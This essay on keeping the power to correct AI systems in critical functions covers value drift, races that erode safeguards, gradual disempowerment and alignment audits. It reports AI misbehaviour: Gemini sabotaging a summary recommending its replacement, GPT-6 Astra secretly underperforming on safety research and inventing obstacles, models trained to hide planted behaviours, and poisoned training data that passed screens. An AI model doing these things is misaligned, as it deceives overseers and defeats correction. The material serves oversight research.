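# Safeguards for keeping the power to correct AI systems that run critical functions

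## What it takes to correct an AI system after giving it authority

Delegating to an AI system means giving it the authority to make decisions that people used to make. A bank delegates when it lets software approve loans, but not when its staff consult the software and then decide for themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into parts, because delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

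How much that matters depends on the task. A critical function is a service whose failure or misuse would seriously harm many people. The *National Critical Functions* list from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, includes electricity generation, water supply, medical care and insurance. Its definition covers "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". The last two matter most for AI because a service can keep running on time and within budget while doing the wrong thing, which is harder to notice than a power cut.

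An invented health insurer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a day. Its managers want the system to pay every claim that the policy covers and refuse the rest, and at first it does so about as well as the staff it replaced. Over some months, it starts refusing complicated claims, such as those involving rare diseases, several conditions at once, or treatments with untidy paperwork. Eventually it wrongly refuses ten of these claims a day, or one in every thousand decisions. Complicated claims are expensive, so the average cost per claim falls. Other customers get answers faster than before, and satisfaction scores rise. The ten people wrongly refused each day barely affect the average score, and some of them are too ill to fill in a survey. The managers therefore see improvement over the past year in every measure they check.

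The insurer has a case of value drift. Value drift is a shift, after delegation, in the aim of a system's decisions away from what its principals (the people it acts for) want. "Aim" here refers to the pattern of decisions, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a wish. Correction power is people's practical ability to notice value drift, decide to act on it and reverse it.

Drift differs from ordinary error because it has a direction. Any system that decides 10,000 claims a day gets some wrong for unrelated reasons, and staff can fix those one at a time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model that managed an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into one concession after another, and it gave away stock, bought a live fish and went broke. The accumulated results showed that it had departed from its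 profit goal, but no single exchange did.

A goal that was wrong from the start is a separate problem. If the managers had told the system to minimise costs, the refusals would follow from that instruction. Restoring last year's version can fix drift, but not a goal that was already wrong last year.

Drift does not always make a system morally worse, because it measures distance from what the principals asked for, and they may have asked for something bad. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated emergency room in which they instructed AI agents to put insured patients first. They counted it as drift when the agents ranked patients by severity instead, which many people would prefer.

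The hardest distinction to make in practice is between drift and sensible adaptation. An insurer's system that refuses more claims during a wave of fraud is adapting sensibly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence, and notes that the field has no agreed criterion for telling the two apart.

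### How drift arises

A model update is the most abrupt cause. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it, but some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A similar update could alter an insurer's claims policy without warning if the insurer rents its model from another company.

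In that episode, OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Clicks often track helpfulness, but people also click thumbs-up when the system agrees with them. OpenAI believes this and its other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Similarly, if the insurer retrained its system on the share of claims closed without an appeal, a closed claim would count as a success even when the patient was too ill to appeal.

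A badly chosen reward can also change a model's behavior gradually. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures above answers that didn't. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions. The habit still spread to answers outside that personality, probably in part because model-written text went back into training. The goblins were harmless, but a tendency to refuse difficult insurance claims could spread from one line of insurance to another in the same way.

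Sometimes a model stays the same while its setting changes. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the algorithm's original coefficients to the records of 7.2 million veterans. Of the patients ranked as high risk, 18.3% were hospitalized or died at the start of the study period, compared with 14.3% four years later, and false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288. The researchers found no significant change before the pandemic, which altered how often veterans saw doctors and were hospitalized.

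This is strictly performance drift, because the algorithm became less accurate at an unchanged job. It starts to become value drift when the new errors are all in the same direction. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, distinguishes the effects of time, changes in the patient population, and changes in workflow, such as documentation practices. If a hospital changed how it fills in its forms, the insurer's reasonable rule about missing paperwork could in effect become a rule against that hospital's patients.

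AI systems can also influence one another. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play more than 3,500 three-player games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the others, and gave the models personality questionnaires before and after. Two of the four models scored clearly more antisocial after the games, and the effect was larger when one opponent had instructions to win by any means. The other two showed small or mixed changes, and one of them scored lower on several antisocial traits. This is therefore a risk with some models, though questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of how a model will behave.

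Menon and colleagues measured how AI agents behaved when told to maximise a simulated fund's profit while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. Working alone, the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. When they took over a fund that a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already steered away from that goal, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. The insurer could face the same problem, because a replacement model that takes over the old model's case files may also adopt its behaviour.

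*ValueFlow* (2026) reports that values can spread between agents in ways that measures of task success do not show, so standard performance figures may not help. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can govern every agent in its own claims pipeline, but cannot govern the outside agents they deal with, such as those in a hospital's billing system.

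### Four steps and the time they take

To correct an AI system, people have to notice that its decisions have changed, diagnose what changed and why, decide to act, and reverse the change.

Noticing an error requires something to compare the system's decisions against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes practitioners who wanted performance baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, and who often lacked correct answers to check a system against. The insurer learns that a refusal was wrong mainly when somebody appeals and wins. A reviewer who reread 100 random decisions a day would find one of the drift refusals about every ten days, and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

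The cause of a problem can take far longer to find than the problem itself. OpenAI measured the rise in goblin mentions in November 2025 but first connected it to the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 the following March. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the root cause, so the habit returned in that model and engineers had to suppress it with an added instruction. Kolla and colleagues retrained the veterans' algorithm without the variables that had shifted most, but the drift remained as large as before.

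Even a good diagnosis doesn't fix the problem unless somebody has the authority and the will to act on it. One participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up. At the insurer, a staff doctor might document the refusals perfectly and find that no manager wants to overrule a system that saves money. Reversal then requires an earlier system, or staff who can do the work. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready and restored it in about 24 hours, but an insurer that has kept neither its old model nor its claims staff can't do the same.

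The time from the start of drift until acceptable operation is restored is the correction time. It begins before anyone has noticed anything. A rough relation connects it to the damage:

harm ≈ (rate of harm × correction time) + harm that cannot be undone

If the insurer needs 120 days to notice a problem, 30 to diagnose it, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to reverse it, ten wrongful refusals a day add up to 1,800 over the 180 days. Halving the time for reversal would spare 50 people, and halving the time to notice would spare 600. If any one step never happens, the problem is never corrected, however fast the other three are. This calculation is crude, since drift usually builds up gradually and the rate of harm is then lower at first, but it shows which steps are most worth speeding up. OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o took about five days from the start of the rollout, but the model's flattery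 was conspicuous enough for users to complain about it, unlike ten wrongful refusals among 10,000 decisions.

The last term of the relation covers harm that no correction can undo. The insurer can reopen 1,800 claims and pay them with interest, but it cannot give back the months in which a patient went without a cancer drug. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on tasks whose effects people cannot undo. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military AI, proposes testing whether people can detect a problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm the effect before unacceptable harm occurs. A claims system may leave them weeks to do this, but a weapon may leave less time than a person needs to read the screen, in which case people have to set the limits beforehand.

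### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

All of this assumes that the AI system does not resist correction. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguished two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, and the distinction shows when this assumption matters. In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems make the decisions, either outright or by approving whatever the systems recommend. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to betray them and rely on the systems not to.

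Kokotajlo compares the first situation to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Another comparison is a board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might scheme until the board could no longer dismiss him, while another would always obey but might still take the organisation in a direction the board never wanted.

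After a decision-handoff, people can still correct the AI system only if there has been no trust-handoff, much as a board can dismiss an obedient executive. After a trust-handoff, correction works only if the system permits it. Some writers think well-disposed systems might return authority voluntarily, but people who rely on that have no power of their own to correct the system.

People can keep the power to correct an AI system but stop using it. In a scenario Kokotajlo describes, a human committee keeps the right to object to a superintelligent system's decisions, but stops objecting because its objections turn out to be mistaken every time. Humans can lose influence this way without any dramatic break, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Kokotajlo also finds it hard to imagine AI systems making all the important decisions under controls so good that they could not take over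 if they tried. He treats the handover of those decisions (decision-handoff) as a strong hint that people are already relying on trust that the systems won't take over (trust-handoff).

Commenters on the post objected that the categories are unclear. One wrote that a company's employees could wreck it if they all chose to, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having handed over trust. This commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are and how far power is concentrated in one AI. Another pointed out that a president who makes every decision from AI-written briefings has handed over more than it seems.

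Both objections help with the insurer, where the distinction between delegating decisions and handing over trust depends on what the claims system has access to. Managers who only let it decide claims have delegated decisions, but they have handed over trust as well if it also writes the monthly reports on its own performance, keeps the logs and controls who may change its settings. This may happen without anyone proposing it at a meeting.

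### Five safeguards

Five safeguards are meant to keep the steps of correction in human hands. Repeated alignment audits, planned investigations of whether a model has hidden or unintended goals or behaviours, help people notice and diagnose problems. Monitoring by other AI systems, which review the model's actions or reasoning while it works, helps people notice problems sooner. A human veto, the authority to block or overturn an AI system's decision, helps people keep the power to decide. Authority that expires unless someone renews it also does this, because the managers must consider on a set date whether to renew it, even in a year when all their figures have improved. A choice of AI providers helps with reversal by giving the insurer something to switch to.

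## How competition removes people from decisions

All five safeguards take money or time. The insurer pays for auditors, doctors who reread refusals and a contract with a second AI provider, so a rival that does without them can charge lower premiums. A safeguard can therefore work as intended and still disappear, because customers move to a firm that never had it.

### A game between two insurers

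Suppose two insurers share a market. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep paying people to check its AI system's refusals. Their yearly profits, in millions, depend on both choices:

| | The rival keeps its checks | The rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer keeps its checks | 10 each | 4 for the insurer, 14 for the rival |
| The insurer drops its checks | 14 for the insurer, 4 for the rival | 8 each |

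If only one firm drops its checks, it saves the reviewers' wages, answers claims faster and wins customers with lower premiums. If both firms drop them, neither wins customers from the other. Competition forces them to pass most of the savings on to customers, and both pay for the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow unchecked mistakes, which leaves them with 8 each.

If the rival keeps its checks, the insurer earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the insurer earns 8 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. Dropping the checks earns the insurer 4 more either way, so it does not need to guess what the rival will do. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their checks and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of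 choices from which nobody gains by changing alone.

The table accounts for patients whose claims the system wrongly refuses only to the extent that they sue. Each firm earns 8 when both drop their checks, so both would gain from a rule that bound them equally. If each earned 12 instead, they would still drop the checks, but they would be content with the result and would probably fight any rule against it.

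The result assumes, among other things, that customers cannot see the checks or do not care about them. If enough customers left a firm that dropped its checks, so that it earned 9 instead of 14, each insurer would do best to keep its checks as long as the other did. Both dropping them would still be an equilibrium, because an insurer that kept its checks while the other dropped them would earn 4 instead of 8. The outcome would then depend on what each insurer expected the other to do. A large enough penalty for dropping the checks would remove that second equilibrium.

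Another assumption is that the firms choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year, and that each will drop its checks for good once it discovers the other has done so. The firm that moves first then gains 4 a year until the rival finds out and loses 2 a year afterwards. If discovery takes a year, the firm does better to keep its checks whenever it values next year's profit at two-thirds or more of this year's. If discovery takes two years, the threshold rises to about 82%. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's would keep its checks as long as it expected the rival to find out within three years.

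So two patient firms that can observe each other may well keep their checks without any law. This is much less likely to hold among twenty firms, where one firm that drops its checks can lead others to follow, and the rest may not agree on which firm was first. Nor does it restrain a newcomer, which has no existing profit of 10 to lose. And a manager who expects to change jobs next year may value later profits at far less than 90%.

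The pressure to remove people from decisions has different sources in different critical functions. A regional grid operator often has no direct competitor but may have cost targets to meet. An army that acts more slowly than its enemy can lose battles and lives.

### Cutting safety by degrees

In the insurers' game, a firm either has checks or lacks them, but real firms can reduce them gradually. The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model in which teams racing to build the first powerful AI choose how much safety to give up.

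Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In a disaster, every team gets 0. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

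Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team gives up a small amount of safety, ε. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of such races end in disaster. With five bitter rivals, the figure is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether.

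Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. With two bitter rivals and μ = 2, the teams take full precautions if they know nothing about capabilities. If each knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to improve its chances of winning. If both know each other's capabilities as well, the probability is about 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when capability matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. They also found that when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding more teams can reduce the risk, since a weak team that cuts its precautions seldom wins against many others.

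This is compatible with the repeated insurers' game because the two involve different information. The insurers restrain themselves because they can observe each other's checks, while the racing teams learn each other's capabilities. An industry could publish how its members check refusals without publishing how good their AI systems are.

The racing model fits an insurance market imperfectly. It exaggerates the pressure in one respect, because an insurer that falls behind loses only some of its customers, whereas the payoff for a team that comes second depends entirely on how it feels about the winner. It understates the pressure in another respect. The winning team in the model takes the risk even though it would suffer from its own disaster as much as anyone, while an insurer has less reason to be careful because its wrongful refusals mainly harm patients.

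### When checking costs more than doing

Neither model explains why checks might become harder to keep as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain this by comparing two costs for every task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it, by having a person establish whether the result is right, follows a different formula:

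cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether a decision was right. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay, even if reading the file takes ten minutes, because whoever vouches for the decision bears the risk of being wrong until the outcome is known. At the insurer, a reviewer can confirm a policy number at once, but whether a patient needed the refused scan may become clear only after the disease has spread.

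The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. Suppose the insurer's work consists of 100 tasks, of which AI does 70 for less than a human wage, and the insurer can afford to verify 50. The gap is then 20 percentage points. This understates the exposure if some of the tasks people can verify are ones that AI does not yet do. If there are 10 of these, people can check only 40 of the 70 tasks that AI has taken over, and the other 30 go unchecked.

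Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. A company can add computing power in months, but an expert needs years to gain experience, often in the junior jobs that AI replaces first. A firm also has good reason to use AI even where it can't verify the results, because it saves wages at once and pays for only part of any later harm. In their model, a firm spends less on verification as its share of the harm falls, and approaches the minimum as that share nears zero. Competitors also benefit from the tools and precedents that a careful firm creates, so each firm is tempted to let others pay for them.

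They then connect the gap to value drift. Let τ be alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning how closely the AI systems' aims match what people intend. Let *T* be the share of human time that goes into steering and verifying AI, and Δm the measurability gap, counted as zero if it is negative. Alignment changes over time according to

change in τ = (1 − τ) × *T* − τ × η × Δm

where η is the drift sensitivity, or how fast alignment decays for a given gap. Human effort pushes alignment up, with smaller returns as it nears 1, and unverified work pulls it down. If nothing else changes, alignment settles at

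τ = *T* / (*T* + η × Δm)

With human effort (*T*) at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 and drift sensitivity (η) set to 1 for illustration, alignment settles at one third. Doubling human effort or halving drift sensitivity raises it to one half. With no human effort, alignment decays towards zero.

A firm can check its AI system more, or choose one that strays less when nobody checks it. This tendency to stray, called drift sensitivity, is high if a system readily games its targets, copes badly with changed conditions or resists correction. It also rises when the AI models that check the system share its blind spots.

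Nobody has measured η for an insurer or any other firm. The equation also assumes that unverified work erodes alignment, so it can show what would follow from that erosion but isn't evidence that the erosion happens.

The forecast of a widening gap is also uncertain. Some results are hard to produce but easy to check, and Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. They also list ways to make verification easier, such as better records of what an AI system did and simulated practice for experts. If these improve as fast as the AI systems do, the gap need not grow. But there is no equivalent of a proof checker for complicated insurance claims, the claims that the insurer's system got wrong.

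Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to rivalry between countries, which they also describe as a prisoner's dilemma. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and assume that alignment work slows capability progress. Under these assumptions, each country cuts alignment work to the minimum. But this definition of security leaves out the harm a country would suffer from its own misaligned systems, so it would make the same choice even without a rival. The 2013 racing model is more convincing on this point because its teams consider the harm a disaster would do and still cut their precautions.

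### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI can also weaken the resistance that voters, courts and employees might offer when firms remove people from decisions. They say institutions have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people's work, which has obliged them to look after people to some extent even without deliberate steering.

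Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers spend most of what the economy produces. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships have needed police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence on people because they have never seen a society without it.

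The insurer used to depend on its staff in the same way, because it could not process claims without them. A nurse who reviewed claims could refuse to sign an unfair denial, complain to a regulator or persuade colleagues to leave. Once the AI system decides all 10,000 claims a day, the company no longer depends on staff who could do these things.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind competitors that give it up. Employers pay payroll taxes and must obey minimum-wage and safety laws for human workers but not for AI systems. Firms also stop training people for work they expect to automate, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation harder to avoid. An institution can become less responsive to the people it serves even if every AI system in it follows its instructions.

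Attempts to repair one institution can make people rely more on another. If people lose their wages, a government could tax AI companies and share out the money. But citizens would then depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which have often been less answerable to their citizens.

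The historical evidence only partly supports this argument. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and treated them terribly, so needing people's labour doesn't guarantee serving their interests. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, helped by institutions built before it found the oil. Modern states also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but do vote. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have done abhorrent things while depending on people. They claim only that this dependence set limits, because societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Their case rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, and they call for ways to measure how much influence people are losing. There is good reason to expect pressure on human control, but little indication of how strong it is or how soon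 it will come.

They also doubt that laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions would be much more than stopgaps. The more value such a law sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it, and the more a country gains by not having it.

### Slow adoption

So far people remain involved in a great deal of work that AI can do, even in companies with the skill and the motive to remove them. Google, for example, builds its own AI systems, which are well suited to programming. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

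Writing code and being responsible for it are evidently separate steps, and Google has automated the first much faster. The 88% is a loose measure of control, though, because steering can mean anything from redesigning a change to giving a short instruction. Managers are also pushing engineers to rely more on AI. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. Some teams at Meta had a target for the first half of 2026 of having 65% of engineers use AI to write more than three-quarters of the code they submit. Such a target gives engineers a reason to hand work to AI but not to take time reviewing it.

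Human involvement has not obviously held Google back. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn and reports that DeepMind's head still promised to keep people overseeing the process. Google may simply keep its engineers because they make the code better. If so, a firm that dropped its checks would not yet earn the 14 it would in the insurers' game.

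In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that in many fields the adoption of AI has lagged decades behind its invention, and they name safety as a major reason.

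How long slow adoption of AI keeps people in decisions depends on why an organisation is slow. Some organisations keep people because they catch the AI system's mistakes, a reason that weakens as models improve. Others are slow because of old software, long contracts and staff who know the existing procedure. These obstacles also shrink over time, and a new insurer that has never had a claims department does not face them. A third group keeps people because a law, a court or an insurance contract makes the company responsible for harm. This requirement can last for decades, as it has in aviation, but only while somebody enforces it, and competitors have an interest in weakening it.

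Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can give people valuable time, but they object to keeping the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would study why drug trials take years, for example, and then try to make them faster. If reformers succeed, they will remove some of the obstacles that keep people involved in decisions today, and they will have to choose which human checks to rebuild deliberately.

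On balance, slow adoption seems to delay the removal of people from decisions rather than prevent it, except where someone is liable for the outcome. The delay is still useful. An insurer that takes five years to automate its claims can use that time to set up safeguards while its experienced staff are still there to help design them.

### Four questions for each safeguard

Competition will not put equal strain on every safeguard. Four questions help to predict which ones will last.

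1. What does it cost per decision? Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims. The company then needs more than a hundred full-time reviewers. Two audits a year at $100,000 each would cost it about five cents a claim. The cheaper the safeguard, the less a rival gains by dropping it.

2. Is its removal visible? Firms in the repeated game restrained themselves only because a rival would find out. Customers and regulators also need to see that a safeguard has gone before they can react. From outside, reviewers who sign every refusal without reading the file look much like reviewers who read it.

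3. Can one firm keep it alone? In the game, the firm that kept its checks earned 4 while its rival earned 14, and few owners would tolerate that for long. A firm can hold on to a safeguard by itself if the safeguard also saves it money or wins it customers. Otherwise its competitors have to keep the safeguard as well.

4. Does it get better or worse as AI improves? A person reading an AI system's decisions faces more of them each year, finds fewer mistakes and may pay less attention as a result. A safeguard that itself uses AI can become cheaper and more capable, although it may also come to share the faults of the system that it is supposed to check.

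## Repeated alignment audits

Ordinary quality control compares a system's output with known answers. Alignment auditors do not know in advance what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, so they have to search. The insurer's managers have plenty of quality control, and all of it shows improvement, but auditors would ask what problems those figures could be missing.

### The steps of an audit

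Auditors need a baseline to recognise drift, which is a record of how the system behaved while people were still content with it. The insurer could keep a copy of the model from the week of its launch, with its instructions and settings. It could also keep 2,000 old claims that experienced doctors have decided without seeing the system's answers. If it rents the model, it should also save the launch version's decisions on those claims, because the provider may withdraw that version. The doctors' decisions matter because the launch version may already have had faults. If it refused too many patients with rare diseases, comparing later versions only with it would not reveal the problem.

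The auditors then choose scenarios that would reveal a bad tendency. A random sample of claims is fair but consists mostly of easy cases, so they would add expensive, rare and badly documented claims, where the company saves most by refusing. AI systems now write much of this test material. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool in which an AI agent turns short written instructions into simulated situations and runs them on the model being tested. Anthropic used 111 such instructions to test 14 leading models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.

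Auditors probe a model by running the scenarios many times and varying them. They could submit the same claim twice, once complete and once without a page that doesn't affect whether the policy covers it. They can also question the model directly, supply the opening words of its answer or, with enough access, examine the numerical activity inside it.

Auditors form hypotheses from the results, such as "the system refuses claims that list more than one diagnosis", and test each by changing a single detail. Google DeepMind has automated part of this work. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a simulated task in which Gemini models had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing them, and sometimes sabotaged it. An AI investigator removed one sentence about wiping the model's weights, and the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%.

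Such matched comparisons can expose a bias that no single answer would reveal. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes one in Anthropic's Claude. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude's estimates each looked reasonable alone, but they were lower for users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI did not lower them.

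The final step is to compare the result with the last audit to see whether any problem is new. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an example. Researchers noticed that when they gave GPT-6 Astra safety research to do, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. To test this, they built matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capability work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show this gap, so the researchers could tell that the behaviour was new. They found no evidence that it was strategic, and one of them thought the model might consider such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

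### Why an audit before release is not enough

An audit before release covers one version of a model in the situations the auditors thought of. It cannot find drift that begins later. An update, a badly chosen reward or a hospital's new paperwork can change the insurer's decisions the day after an audit finds no problems.

Real use also reveals faults that were already there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried out a model trained for very long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its safeguards before restoring limited access.

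Some events should therefore trigger a new audit even if none is scheduled. The clearest is a change to the model, whether the provider updates it or the insurer retrains it or rewrites its instructions. Changes around the model can matter as much, such as a new claims form, a new group of patients or a connection to another company's AI agents. So can a shift in results, such as a rise in refusals of complicated claims or in successful appeals. Extending the system's authority should also trigger an audit. The insurer could require one before its system takes on a new type of claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a similar rule, requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

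Gradual drift may set off none of these triggers, so the insurer also needs audits on fixed dates. Suppose that it holds one every *d* days and that each has a probability *q* of exposing the drift. The first audit after the drift begins comes *d*/2 days later on average, and every miss adds another *d* days. This gives

average days until discovery = *d* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

If auditors check a system every 180 days and have an even chance of finding a fault each time, they take 270 days on average to find it. A system that wrongly refuses ten patients a day would refuse 2,700 in that time. Auditing every 90 days halves both figures. But this calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. Auditors who reuse the same scenarios may miss it every time, so they should vary their methods while keeping a fixed core of tests for comparison.

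Several studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the insurer should repeat the audit after retraining, even if it has screened the new training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, it wrote data that passed the screen and made the small model misaligned. Because this attack was deliberate, the study shows that such data can exist, but not how often a company would come across it by accident.

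Other researchers have found the same weakness even when no model was assigned to defeat the screen. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two automated screens flagged neither version of a training set, although one version misaligned the model and the other did not. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misaligned answers after training on examples that were all acceptable in their original context, so a filter that judges examples one by one may not be enough. A partial remedy, proposed in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is to calculate how each example would change the model instead of judging its text. Screening is still worth doing, but only testing the retrained model can show what it learned.

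### How often auditors find a hidden behaviour

Auditing ordinary models cannot show everything that audits miss, because nobody has a full list of those models' faults. Researchers therefore plant faults in models and test whether auditors find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in language models. One model agreed with users who were wrong, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

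Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. Models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that gave them evasive answers to copy or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. The stricter method cut the rates to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

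An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each of the 56 and finished with up to ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, one of which was ordinary chat alone. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
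|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User imitation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had produced | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The researchers' earlier summary gave about 37% for ordinary chat. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user imitation, it writes what a user might say next, which can reveal the kind of conversation it learned from. These techniques made almost no difference until a helper model used them systematically. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well as the best three in the table.

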